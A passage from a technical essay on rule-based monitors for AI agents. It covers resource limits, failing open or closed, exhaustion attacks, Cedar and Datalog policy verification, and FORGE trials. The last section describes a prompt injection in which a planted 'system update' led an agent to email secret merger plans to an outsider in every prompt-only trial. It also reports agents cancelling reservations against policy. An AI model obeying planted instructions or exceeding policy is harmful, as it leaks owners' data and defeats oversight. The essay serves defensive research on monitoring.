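    call_with_inference_limit(G, 10000, R),
    ( R == inference_limit_exceeded -> throw(unfinished(G)) ; true ).
```

The arrow means "then" and the semicolon means "otherwise". The monitor runs the query `finished(allow(refund(a)))`, which evaluates the original rules inside `finished`. When it reaches the limit, the engine abandons the entire query, including the "not", so no rule can turn the missing answer into a permission. The monitor receives the exception and blocks the refund, which is called *failing closed*; releasing the refund would be *failing open*.

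A rule with its own catch-all error handler could intercept the exception and carry on. SICStus Prolog has prevented this for its time limits since version 4.1.3, when normal exception handlers stopped intercepting time-outs.

The Haskell version of Biscuit has separate errors for too much time, too many facts and too many rounds, and another for an evaluation that finished but did not satisfy the policy. An application gets no permission in any of these cases, but its operators need to know which one occurred. They may need to review the customer after a completed refusal, whereas after a "too many facts" error they need to check the rules or the limit.

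The Rust library has a function for queries that should return exactly one answer. If the query finishes with no answers or with two, the function returns the error "Reached Datalog execution limits", even though the search was complete. An operator who counted those errors to decide whether the limits were too low would get a misleading total.

Kubernetes lets whoever writes the policy choose whether an unfinished check fails closed or open. According to a discussion on GitHub, when a rule for checking changes exceeds its computation limit, the server aborts the check and applies a setting called `failurePolicy`. The value "Fail" rejects the change and "Ignore" lets it through.

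### Requiring proof of permission

The shop can also rewrite the rules so that a permission never depends on a failed search:

```
allow(refund(X)) :- screened(X).
```

Here `screened(X)` is a fact that a nightly program records after searching all of X's links and finding no fraud. If a check stops early, the engine has not derived a permission, so the monitor blocks the refund under default deny. This rule is safe even with an engine that treats every unfinished search as a "no".

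The search for fraud now runs at night, and the nightly program needs its own limit. It must record nothing for an account whose search it did not finish. A recorded fact can also become outdated, because a customer screened at midnight may share a card with a fraudster hours later. Alternatively, the agent can submit a set of accounts as proof for the monitor to check, as described earlier. That check uses current records, and the time it takes depends on the size of the set.

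But policies tend to acquire exceptions. If somebody later adds `not suspended(X)` as a second condition, an unfinished search for a suspension can again produce a permission. A simple program can at least list every "not" that a permission depends on, so a reviewer can check that the search each one triggers is short and certain to finish.

### Handing the case to a person

A refund can usually wait an hour, so the shop could pass unfinished checks to its staff. For account a, the record of the search would show them the engine alternating between a and b, and an employee who opened b's card records would find c almost immediately.

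Staff workload depends on how many checks fail to finish. In a hypothetical example, if the shop handles 10,000 refunds a day and 0.5% of the checks reach the limit, staff receive 50 cases. At six minutes each, those take five hours a day. If the number rises to 500, either the queue grows or people start approving cases without reading them. The shop also needs a rule for whether cases that nobody has reviewed by a deadline fail open or closed.

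### "Undefined" as an answer

Grosof and Swift propose that the engine return a third truth value, *undefined*, where it has cut its reasoning short. Their method, radial restraint, limits the size of terms, not the number of steps. The user chooses a *norm*, which measures the size of a term, and sets a bound on it. The engine treats statements within the bound as usual. When it derives a larger one, it replaces the part beyond the bound with a variable and marks the shortened statement as undefined. Because the variable can stand for anything, one entry in the table covers infinitely many large statements, and the table stays finite.

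The original `linked` rules do not need this, because tabling alone finishes on them. The rules that count the steps between an account and fraud do need it. To fit the method, they can write each number as a term in which `s(N)` means "one more than N", so that `s(s(0))` is two:

```
steps(X,0) :- known_fraud(X).
steps(X,s(N)) :- shares_card(X,Y), steps(Y,N).
linked(X) :- steps(X,N).
```

Let the norm be the depth of nesting, with the predicate itself as level 1. The statement `steps(a,s(s(0)))` then has depth 4. If the bound is also 4, the engine ends with two answers for account a:

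```
steps(a,s(s(0)))        true
steps(a,s(s(s(V))))     undefined
```

The second answer covers every distance of three or more. The first is enough to prove `linked(a)`, so the shop refuses the refund.

Suppose account z is five cards away from fraud. The engine's only answer for z is "three or more: undefined", so `linked(z)` and its negation are both undefined. The engine derives neither a definite denial nor a definite permission, and the monitor can block the refund or refer it to staff. If the engine had treated the cut-off as a "no", the shop would have paid the refund. The honest couple still get their refund, because the engine finds no answers of any size for them and so returns a definite "no".

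Grosof and Swift prove that every query finishes if the chosen abstraction allows only finitely many terms. They also prove that every true or false answer agrees with the one an unbounded search would give. Raising the bound can settle more cases without reversing any already settled. With a bound of 7, for example, the engine proves that z is linked.

*Non-Monotonic Bounded Reasoners* (Baldi and D'Asaro, 2025) proposes a family of logics in which shallow reasoning relies more on provisional conclusions and deeper reasoning comes closer to classical logic. This may describe people well, but a monitor that allows a payment based on a provisional conclusion cannot take the payment back if deeper reasoning overturns that conclusion.

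Grosof and Swift built their method into XSB, a Prolog system known for tabling. In their tests, tracking depth added 0 to 4% to the running time when no bound was in force. The method doesn't replace a time limit, because the number of terms within a depth bound can still be enormous. In 2013, Grosof and Swift listed combining the method with timeouts as work in progress.

A statement can also be "undefined" because of how the rules are written. The rules that made each customer trusted if not suspect, and suspect if not trusted, leave both statements undefined in this semantics, even with unlimited time. Staff would have to rewrite those rules, while z's case calls for a larger bound. SWI-Prolog provides separate markers for the two causes, and a third for a cap on the number of answers. Few programmers are likely to use them soon, since the feature "really needs more documentation", according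 to a reply in the forum thread *Tabling of cyclic terms*. The reply refers readers to the research papers and XSB's test suite.

### Choosing the number

A limit that is too low blocks honest customers, and one that is too high wastes time on hopeless searches. docs.rs' *ResourceLimits*, the documentation for a rule library, lists typical use beside each cap. Source texts are usually about 5 KB and the limit is 5 MB, a thousand times as much. Expressions usually nest about 3 levels deep and the limit is 7. The documentation thus lets users compare each cap with their own data. A shop can measure its own use as follows:

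1. Run the checks on real requests under a very high limit, without letting the results affect customers, and record the steps, time and memory that each one takes.
2. Add the most expensive inputs that staff can construct, such as the largest plausible group of accounts on one card.
3. Set a trial limit above a high percentile of the real costs.
4. Have staff examine every real request above the trial limit and count the legitimate ones it would block.

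Suppose the shop records 300,000 refund checks in a month, on an engine that runs a million steps a second. Half the checks take fewer than 400 steps, and 99.9% take fewer than 20,000. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Limit in steps | Longest possible check | Refunds over the limit | Legitimate refunds among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.02 s | 300 | 290 |
| 50,000 | 0.05 s | 80 | 72 |
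| 200,000 | 0.2 s | 6 | 0 |

A limit at the 99.9th percentile would block almost ten legitimate refunds a day. It would also keep blocking the same people, because most of the 72 legitimate refunds whose checks take more than 50,000 steps come from one firm whose 400 employees share a company card. Each account has a record linking it to each of the other 399, so a check on any of them examines about 160,000 records.

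The firm's refunds are only just within the limit of 200,000. If the firm hires 50 more people, the number of records will rise to about 202,000 and all its refunds will exceed the limit at once. The shop should therefore repeat the measurement as its data grows and watch for checks that come close to the limit.

A better solution in this case is to change the rules so that a card is tainted when a linked account uses it, and an account is linked when it uses a tainted card. The engine then needs one record per employee instead of one per pair. The check takes around a thousand steps and stays manageable as the firm grows.

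The limit of 200,000 looks slightly better in the table than it is, because the shop chose it after seeing the results. The shop should test it on the next month's requests. If none of another 300,000 legitimate refunds exceeds the limit, the true rate of legitimate refunds exceeding it is probably below 1 in 100,000. This assumes that requests over the limit arrive independently, which would no longer hold if the shop gained a new corporate customer.

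The shop can then add a clock limit of, say, two seconds, for code that the step count misses. In normal use, the step limit should stop a check before the clock does, because anyone who later repeats the check with the same engine and facts will see it stop at the same point.

### Deliberate exhaustion

An attacker can deliberately make checks take a lot of computation. If the monitor fails open, an attacker who can push a check past its limit gets the action released. If it fails closed, the action stays blocked, but the attacker can keep the engine so busy that other customers' checks also run out of time.

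A higher limit lets such an attack occupy more processors with the same number of requests. If each processor runs a million steps a second, 50 requests a second that each use 200,000 steps keep ten processors fully occupied. With a limit of 20,000 steps, they occupy only one. A check that reaches its limit also wastes the work it has already done. In the Kubernetes example on GitHub, an expression with 29 authorization checks would run 28 of them before reaching the limit.

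Most defences limit what one person can make the engine do. The monitor can reject an oversized request before starting a search, and give each customer a time budget so that one customer's heavy checks do not hold up everyone else's. The shop can also limit the facts that customers create, for example by capping the number of cards per account, because anyone who can register hundreds of cards can enlarge the network that the fraud rules have to search. A sudden rise in unfinished checks should trigger an alert, whether it comes from an attack or a faulty rule.

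### When blocking is the dangerous choice

Failing closed suits a refund, because a late refund does little harm and a fraudulent one is hard to recover. For some actions, though, blocking is the worse choice. Suppose an agent that manages a data centre tries to cut the power to a smoking battery, and the check on that action reaches its limit before finishing. Blocking the action could let a fire spread.

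The choice can be put as a comparison of costs. Let p be the chance that an action with an unfinished check is harmful, H the cost of releasing a harmful action, and B the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Failing open has the lower expected cost only if

p × H < (1 − p) × B,

which is the same as p < B / (H + B). With invented figures, if a fraudulent refund costs $200 and a delayed honest one costs $5 in goodwill, the threshold is 5/205, or about 2.4%. The shop should fail closed unless it is confident that almost all unfinished checks concern honest customers. If a needless shutdown costs $10,000 and a fire costs $1,000,000, the threshold is about 99%, so the monitor should release the shutdown even if most such requests are false alarms.

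p must be estimated from requests whose checks did not finish, because these may be very different from ordinary requests. If 1% of all refund requests are fraudulent but fraudsters cause half of the unfinished checks, p is close to 50%. An attacker who learns that emergency actions fail open will try to make other actions look like emergencies.

Failing closed can also let a fault in one check stop a whole system. The Kubernetes project gives this as a reason to run rules inside its own server. If the rules run on separate services instead, a change may have to pass several of them, and each one lowers the expected availability. If a change needs ten services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all ten are available only 99.0% of the time. The system then refuses changes for about seven hours a month, possibly including the change that would repair it.

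For urgent actions, the operator can avoid much of the dilemma by adding a small, separate rule set that is certain to finish quickly. For example, a rule could permit a power cut whenever a hardware smoke sensor reports smoke in the same room, which takes one lookup and no search. The monitor would apply this rule set whenever the full check reached its limit, and would still block the power cut if the sensor reported no smoke.

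## What it costs to verify hand-written rules

An engineer can check the smoke-sensor rule by reading it, but not a refund policy with 300 rules from four departments. Verifying a policy of that size means checking separately whether the engine follows the definition of its language, whether the rule set has the properties its authors want, such as never paying a linked account, and whether the rules match what people meant.

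A "yes" to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose managers want to require approval for every refund above $500, including postage, but the rule adds up only the item prices. Even if the engine computes every total correctly and the rule is consistent with the other 299, the shop will refund $515 without approval when the items cost $495 and the postage $20.

The work also falls to different people. An engine's makers can verify it once for all its users, but only the shop can say what it meant by $500.

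### Proving and testing the engine

The best-documented figures come from Cedar. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team writes the main components twice. The first version is a short, readable model in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The second is the production code in Rust, a mainstream language. The team proves properties of the model, then runs both versions on millions of random inputs and looks for differences.

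One of the proved properties is deny-overrides. The model allows a request only if its list of satisfied forbid policies is empty, so one satisfied forbid policy is enough to deny the request. Lean checks each step of the proof. The team also proved that the order of the policies never changes a decision and that every function in the model finishes.

The hardest proof concerns the validator, the tool that checks policies before anyone uses them. It establishes that a policy the validator accepts will never cause a type error, such as comparing a number with a customer. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, which dates from spring 2024, this proof runs to 4,686 lines of Lean and took 18 person-days. The sizes of the components at about that time, in lines of code, were:

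| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |

The proofs apply only to the model. The team considered running the Lean version in production, but few developers know Lean, and tracing a fault could mean reading C code that Lean had generated. Proving the Rust code correct was not practical either, because the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library. As a compromise, the team compares the Rust code with the model on random inputs, which leaves some doubt about whether the two always behave the same way.

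Good random test inputs take work to generate. If a program generates policies and data independently, most policies refer to things that don't exist, and the tests mainly exercise the error handling. Cedar's generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that use the data. Even so, about a third of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", so the team added another generator that produces more varied expressions. Each of the eight tests runs for six hours a day on four virtual processors, for a total of 192 processor-hours a day.

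By early 2024, work on Cedar's Lean proofs had exposed 4 bugs and random testing had exposed 21. The team found 10 of those 21 by comparing the production code with the model. They found the other 11 by testing properties that need no model, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. Most of the 21 date from before Cedar became open source, so some of the comparisons probably used an earlier model written in Dafny.

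The totals do not mean that testing is five times as useful as proof. The proofs caught a case in which the validator never finished, which random testing had missed because it was very unlikely to generate the right input. Testing covered the parser, which has no model, and found three faults in the validator before the soundness proof was complete.

Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that random testing missed. One was a mistake in the production version of `in`, the operator that would decide whether an account belongs to the group `fraud_linked`. The developers have fixed it, but a fraud policy would use that part of the engine most.

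The choice of proof language also affected how much work verification took. Dafny proves simple properties automatically, but it was less suited to long proofs like the one about the validator. In *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, Shah compared Dafny and Lean when the move to Lean was about half done. The description of the policy language shrank from 1,687 lines to 936, and average checking time fell from 115 seconds to 62. Part of the reduction came from the team redesigning and simplifying the validator during the move.

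Even a verified engine depends on accurate facts and on every action being submitted to it for checking, so a shop that connects Cedar to its own payment tools has to test that connection itself.

### Conflicts, redundancy and gaps

Even a perfect engine will run a badly organised rule set. Suppose the shop has three rules:

- allow refunds of up to $500;
- allow refunds that a manager has approved;
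- refuse refunds to linked accounts.

A *conflict* occurs when two rules give opposite verdicts on the same request, as might happen when a manager approves a refund to an account linked to fraud. Deny-overrides blocks the refund, but perhaps the shop wanted the manager's approval to take precedence. A rule is *redundant* if removing it would never change a decision, as with a fourth rule that allowed approved refunds of up to $500. A *gap* is a case that no rule covers, such as an unapproved refund of $600 to an account with no links to fraud. Under default deny the monitor blocks it, which may be what the shop wants.

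Three yes-or-no conditions produce only eight cases, and a person can check them all. The work grows quickly as rules are added. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 rules make 44,850 pairs. At one minute per pair, a reviewer working 40 hours a week would need almost 19 weeks.

Comparing rules in pairs also misses some problems. Suppose one rule allows approved refunds up to $500, another allows approved refunds above $500, and a third allows all approved refunds. The first two together make the third redundant, but neither does so alone.

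Checking every case avoids this, but each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases. Twenty conditions produce 1,048,576 cases, which a computer can check easily. Sixty conditions would take over 36,000 years to check at a million cases a second. Amounts and names add even more cases because each can take a vast number of values.

### Turning Cedar policies into formulas

An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") looks for values that make a formula true. It uses known facts about numbers, text and sets to rule out many possibilities at once instead of checking them one by one. It either returns suitable values or reports that none exist, though on some kinds of formula it may stop without an answer.

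Suppose somebody changes a limit from `amount < 500` to `amount <= 500` and wants to know whether the two versions ever give different results. They can write a formula that requires one condition to be true and the other false, then run a solver on it. The solver returns 500. If it had reported that no such amount exists, the two versions would give the same result for every amount.

Cedar's designers kept the language small enough for solvers to settle questions like this for entire policy sets. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, gives the example of a learning website with a policy that lets every user take introductory computer science courses. The question is whether the policy denies every request. The translation produces a formula that is true when the policy permits something, which in simplified form is:

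```
"CS" is an ancestor of the course, and the course's level is "100"
```

The solver satisfies this with a course called "Lean 101", at level 100 in the category "CS". The course is a counterexample to the claim that the policy denies every request.

The translation must also exclude impossible data, such as a category that contains itself. A formula about every category that could exist might make the solver time out or return "unknown", so the translation states the restriction only for the items that the policy can refer to. This keeps the question solvable, but the solver can still produce impossible data about other items, as in Torlak's example, where the category "All" becomes its own ancestor.

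Torlak's software SymCert, which shares its name with the paper, repairs the solver's output so that developers get a counterexample Cedar can run. It keeps the solver's values for the items that matter to the policy and gives every other item no ancestors, so those items cannot create a cycle. It then discards everything outside a finite set of relevant items.

SymCert also comes with a Lean proof that when the analysis reports that no counterexample exists, there is none, and that any counterexample it reports is real. Earlier work on Cedar had only a pencil-and-paper proof for part of the translation.

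The central theorem is that translating a policy into a formula and then filling in the details of a request gives the same result as evaluating the policy on that request. Torlak first attempted to prove this directly in Dafny. The attempt produced about 8,000 lines for a subset of Cedar and was hard to maintain. The Lean version splits the theorem into two simpler claims:

1. It makes no difference whether the details are filled in before or after the translation.
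2. If all the details are filled in beforehand, the translation reduces to the policy's actual result.

By the first claim, one can move the details to the front, and by the second, what comes out is the right answer. Given the two claims, the theorem itself takes four lines to prove. The claims took much longer:

| Work in Lean, as reported in 2026 | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| SymCert's models | 2,239 | 158 |
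| SymCert's proofs | 21,747 | 505 |
| Models of five analyses built on SymCert | 39 | under 1 |
| Proofs for those five analyses | 512 | 7 |

The two SymCert rows total 663 hours, or about 83 eight-hour days. After that, five useful analyses took one day. They test whether a policy set denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows everything another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets never allow the same request.

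A demonstration tool built on SymCert examined eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. In three of them it found possible mistakes, which were redundant policies and policies that others made irrelevant. The median time to solve a query was under 40 milliseconds for every application, and generating it took less than 20 more. At 60 milliseconds a query, running one query for each of the 44,850 pairs among 300 policies would take about 45 minutes on one laptop. That time is a guess, because the largest example had only 15 policies.

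Some parts must still be taken on trust. The proofs assume that the solver is correct, and the service AWS runs is a Rust version that the team tests daily against the Lean one. The analysis also covers only the policies, so it cannot detect a mistake in the outside program that fills the group `fraud_linked`.

### Why Datalog is harder to compare

The shop could use recursive Datalog to keep the fraud rule inside the rule set, but it would lose some of these checks. Shmueli (1993), in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable*, proved that no program can decide for every pair of Datalog rule sets whether they always give the same answers. A Datalog check always finishes on a given set of facts, but two rule sets are equivalent only if they give the same answers on every possible set of facts.

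The proof relies on *context-free grammars*, which are lists of rules for building strings of symbols. Datalog can imitate such a grammar. In a simplified version of the construction, these rules recognise a path made of some number of "open" steps followed by the same number of "close" steps:

```
s(X,Z) :- open(X,Y), close(Y,Z).
s(X,Z) :- open(X,Y), s(Y,W), close(W,Z).
```

Suppose we turn two grammars into Datalog rules in this way. If the second grammar produces every string that the first does, the second rule set accepts every path that the first accepts. If the second grammar lacks one of those strings, a path that spells it out is a set of facts on which the second rule set misses an answer. A program that could always tell whether one rule set covers another could therefore also tell whether one grammar covers another. Mathematicians had already proved that no program can do that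 for all grammars, and that none can always tell whether two grammars produce exactly the same strings.

Shmueli adds that no program can always decide whether removing one condition from a rule would change anything. By similar reasoning, no program can always recognise a redundant rule. Tools can still settle many cases, but every tool will fail on some rule sets.

A simpler question is whether a rule set can ever produce an answer, and there is a general way to settle it if the rules contain no "not". When the rules mention no particular constants, it is enough to invent a single account and give the engine every possible fact about it. Any derivation from other facts still works if every name is replaced with that account, so if the engine derives nothing from the invented facts, it will never derive anything from real ones.

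The same test can show that `allow` and `deny` never both hold. It has limited use for finding real conflicts, because the invented account is at once an honest customer, a known fraudster and a manager, so nearly any two rules conflict on it.

Adding "not" removes even this. Suppose `old` and `new` are two versions of a recursive rule:

```
differs(X,Y) :- old(X,Y), not new(X,Y).
```

This rule can produce an answer only if the new version misses something the old one finds. Shmueli's theorem rules out a program that can always tell whether such a rule ever produces an answer. The shop's refund rules contain a "not", so they belong to this harder class.

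Equivalence is decidable for simple rules without recursion or negation, so a tool can compare those parts of a policy completely. Palumbo and colleagues propose checking Datalog policies before use for contradictions, redundant rules, and conditions that would block a sensitive action, but they note that these checks are not always complete for recursive rules.

The shop can also compare two versions on every small set of facts. With four accounts there are 16 possible `shares_card` facts and 4 possible `known_fraud` facts, which makes 2^20 combinations, the same 1,048,576 as before. This would expose a new version of `linked` that followed links only one step, because the two versions give different results on a chain of three accounts. A version that stopped after three steps would pass, because that mistake first shows up with five accounts, which have about a billion combinations.

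Lastly, the shop can run both versions on its real records and list every account whose verdict changes. This check always finishes, but it covers only today's records.

### What the rules were supposed to mean

None of these checks can show whether the shop asked for the right thing. People who built large rule systems in the 1980s had the same problem.

In 1982 Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe described a program for checking the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on drug treatment for cancer patients. The program grouped rules by what they determined, such as a dose, and tabulated the combinations of their conditions. It could then flag conflicts, redundant rules and combinations with no rule. But a combination with no rule might be a forgotten case or one that never occurs in a patient, and a medical expert had to decide which.

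The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to work out the parts for customers' orders. XCON's rule set grew from hundreds of rules to thousands during the 1980s, while Digital kept changing its products. A new cabinet or cable could make a previously correct rule wrong, so keeping the rules correct was a permanent job.

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. Much of the Act translates easily into rules. For example, under the original Act, a person born in the UK after it took effect was a British citizen if either parent was a citizen or had settled in the country. This can be written as two rules, one for each way a parent can qualify.

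The Act's provision for abandoned babies is harder. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". With negation as failure, the engine can assume a qualifying parent when it has no proof otherwise. If the parents turn up ten years later and neither qualifies, the engine would stop deriving citizenship as soon as somebody added that fact. Whether the child should lose citizenship under the law in that case is a legal question that no check of the program can settle.

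A refund policy has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the shop's handbook says to pay "unless there is evidence of fraud", somebody has to decide who should look for evidence and whether an unfinished investigation counts.

### Having a language model write the rules

Language models can now draft the rules from a written policy, which saves typing but adds a new source of mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues note that a model may leave out a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or get a condition wrong. They check for *coverage*, meaning that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule, and *faithfulness*, meaning that the text justifies every rule.

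The checks catch different mistakes. If the handbook has a 90-day limit on refunds and no rule mentions it, the coverage check fails. If a rule refuses refunds on gift cards and the handbook has no such restriction, the faithfulness check fails. In describing the two checks, Palumbo and colleagues don't say how many errors the checks catch or how long they take.

*Policy Walkthrough*, an online demonstration, applies this process to an airline policy clause by clause, turning seven English sentences into nine clauses. For instance, the policy lets gold members cancel any reservation, but lets silver and regular members cancel only if they have travel insurance. Two of the nine clauses are guards with no source in the English. They refuse a cancellation or a flight change if the agent has not yet looked up the reservation. A strict faithfulness check would flag both, but they are sensible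 because the other rules depend on data from the lookup.

Four of the other clauses are redundant. The first clause allows every action unless a denial overrides it, so the clauses that allow gold members or insured customers to cancel never change a verdict. Gold members are exempt because the denial rule applies only to members who are not gold. An editor who removed that exception from the denial rule might wrongly assume that the separate permission would still protect gold members.

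The guard on cancellations has a more serious flaw. In simplified form, it reads:

```
deny_cancel(R) :- asks_cancel(R), not found(insurance,_).
```

The insurance condition does not mention R, the reservation the customer wants to cancel. Suppose a regular member has two reservations, one insured and one uninsured. The agent looks up the insured one and then tries to cancel the uninsured one. The guard does not apply, because the agent has found insurance details for some reservation. The denial rule does not apply either, because the agent has never found the answer "no insurance", so the default allows the cancellation. This follows from the published rules unless the software behind them ties each lookup to its reservation in some other way.

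The demonstration includes a table of 12 test cases with the expected decision for each, and describes it as covering every combination of attributes. It cannot reveal this flaw because each case involves only one reservation. The remedy is to include the reservation in the condition:

```
deny_cancel(R) :- asks_cancel(R), not found(R,insurance,_).
```

The airline rules that Palumbo and colleagues print for their benchmark tests check whether the agent has retrieved the particular reservation and whether the policy allows that reservation to be cancelled.

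A wrong translation can thus pass every test someone wrote. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites research on a similar problem with solvers, where a formula misstates the original text but the solver still returns the expected verdict. Tests that check only the verdict cannot detect this mistake, so someone also has to compare the formula with the text.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a service AWS sells as part of Bedrock Guardrails, combine translation and solving to test whether a language model's answers agree with a written policy. According to AWS, the service splits a document into small units, translates these into logic and combines them into one model. The customer then reviews and edits the rules and variables.

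AWS recommends testing the rules with generated scenarios and testing the translation from ordinary language into logic with sample questions and answers. Since November 2025 the service has also been able to generate the questions and answers. That saves the customer work, but if the model's version of the policy is wrong, the questions it generates may contain the same error, so the customer should write some independently.

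The policy is translated before use, when people have time to inspect the result. The service must also translate each answer it checks, and nobody reviews that translation while a customer waits. If a chatbot promises a refund "within a couple of weeks", the translator has to decide whether this means 14 days.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) gives the latest figure, "up to 99% accuracy". AWS's earlier *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) explains that the percentage refers to detecting correct responses. "Up to" makes it the seller's best case. To apply it to a refund policy, a shop would need to know which policies and answers AWS tested, how many of the answers were wrong, and how much people had corrected the rules beforehand.

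According to *VERAFI* (2025), the service implements an approach by Bayless and colleagues, in which a language model translates a policy into formulas for a solver. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that their system exceeds 99% *soundness*, meaning that it almost never accepts an invalid statement. That is the more important error for a shop to avoid, but the figure doesn't measure how many valid statements the system fails to confirm, and even a checker that never confirmed anything would have perfect soundness.

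Even a 1% error rate can matter when a checker handles many answers. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day about refunds and 500 of them are wrong. If the checker accepts 1% of the wrong answers, five customers a day receive false information that the checker has approved. The checker's actual error rate would depend on how clearly the shop had written its policy.

### Paying again after a change

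If the shop lowers its limit for unapproved refunds from $500 to $300, it does not have to redo any proofs about the engine, because Cedar's proofs hold for any policy in the language.

Cedar's developers have to extend the proofs when the language itself changes. Torlak reports how much work three additions took. Support for dates and durations took 26 person-days in the main Lean model and 8 in SymCert. Labels that users can attach to items took 1 day in the main model and 4 in SymCert. A type with a fixed list of values took 3 days in the main model but a few minutes in SymCert, which already had something similar.

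The shop has to check its own rule set again. If it uses Cedar and each request includes the total as a number, it can use the solver to check whether the old and new versions ever give different verdicts on a refund of $300 or less, or on one above $500. If the solver finds no such refund, the change affects only the amounts in between. The check takes almost no time to run, but somebody has to know what to check. With recursive Datalog, the shop would have to rely on testing small sets of facts and comparing the two versions' verdicts on its own records.

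Every time the policy changes, someone who understands it has to decide again what it means. If the refund limit changes, for example, they have to decide whether the new limit applies to a refund that a customer requested yesterday, and whether two $200 requests for the same order count as one $400 request. They then have to rewrite the handbook and check that the new rule matches it, even if a language model drafts the rule.

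There seems to be no published figure for how long it takes to verify hand-written rules. Torlak's hours are for building the analysis tools, and AWS's accuracy figure does not include the customer's time. As a rough illustration, if a careful reading takes ten minutes per rule, 300 rules take 50 hours. Rereading only the 30 rules that change in a given month takes five hours, but it misses any unchanged rule whose meaning depends on one that changed. For example, if the shop changes its definition of `linked`, the rule that refuses refunds to linked accounts keeps the same wording but applies to different customers.

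## What rule enforcement has done in tests with AI agents

A policy that passes every check on paper can still fail in use, because the agent may reach a tool by an unguarded route or give up on the whole task after one refusal. Finding such failures requires trials with working agents. Palumbo and colleagues ran the most detailed trials, four experiments with their Datalog monitor, FORGE. The designers of two other systems, AgentSpec and AGENT-C, have also published results.

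### How FORGE tracks influence

FORGE records an agent's work as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point, and an arrow runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary:

1. The agent asks for the document.
2. The file system returns it, with a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address.
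3. The agent asks for a confidential file.
4. The file system returns that too.
5. The agent tries to send an email to the outside address.

Sending an email is normally harmless, so the monitor has to know what led to this one. Five rules are enough, here in simplified form:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E,F), tainted(F).
secret(E) :- sensitive_input(E).
secret(E) :- depends_on(E,F), secret(F).
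deny(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

The first four rules have the same form as the shop's `linked` rules and follow the arrows back over any number of steps. The engine derives a denial because event 5 depends on both event 2, which is untrusted, and event 4, which is secret. An email that depended on only one of them would be sent.

Nobody can tell which parts of its input a language model actually used, so FORGE builds a graph with an arrow from every message the model received to each reply. Superfluous arrows lead to more blocking, but a missing arrow can hide an attack. The graph avoids one kind of false alarm. If one agent reads a malicious page and another agent, which never hears from the first, later sends an email, a chronological log would list the page before the email, but the graph would have no path between them.

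FORGE's engine checks the user's credentials itself, so an agent cannot claim to act for somebody else. When the monitor blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, often with a suggested alternative. Palumbo and colleagues claim to be the first to apply Datalog to the security of running agents, and the first to offer such monitoring for several agents at once.

### Stopping a leak

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, had access to an email tool and files with four levels of secrecy. The attack was a document containing a fake system update, with instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". With only a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent sent the plans in 5 of 5 trials. With FORGE, the agent leaked nothing in 5 trials under each of three set-ups, and it completed a harmless email task every time.

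One set-up used the rules above and blocked six attempts to email outsiders. The other two used a military-style clearance policy. The agent could read only files at or below its own clearance, and could write only to people whose clearance was at least as high. In one, the agent had top-secret clearance, read the merger plans and then failed nine times to email outsiders. In the other, it had the lower "secret" clearance and never saw the plans.

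The clearance policy compares the recipient's clearance with the agent's and ignores what the email contains, so an agent with top-secret clearance could not send a public brochure to a customer.

With only five trials, a defence that failed at random 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing them all. But FORGE's rules do not fail at random, so the trials mainly show that Palumbo and colleagues had connected the monitor correctly for this one attack.

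### Customer service

The second experiment is closer to the work of a refund agent. It used 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer conversations. Three models attempted each task four times with FORGE and four times without it, for 1,968 trials in each condition. Their prompts included the company's policy in both conditions.

| | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE | All four attempts succeed, without | All four attempts succeed, with |
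|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64% | 72% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34% | 62% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76% | 68% |
| Airline, average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail, average | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

Blocking raised success because breaking the policy in these tasks usually means failing the task. Of the 93 airline calls that FORGE blocked, 42 would have cancelled reservations that did not qualify, and 22 would have added bags the customer had not asked for. The agent could correct itself after a refusal, and it completed 52 of the 68 airline trials and 108 of the 131 retail trials in which FORGE blocked a call.

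Gemini's drop in success on the airline tasks is probably due to chance. FORGE blocked Gemini's actions on only two of the 50 tasks, and Gemini's success on those two rose. The whole drop came from the other 48, where FORGE blocked nothing. By the same reasoning, part of GPT-5.2's gain is probably due to chance too. The share of airline tasks that it completed in all four attempts rose by 28 points, but about 8 of those points came from tasks on which FORGE blocked nothing.

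The success rates also don't capture some of what FORGE prevents, because the benchmark mostly scores the final state of the database. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those trials received full marks.

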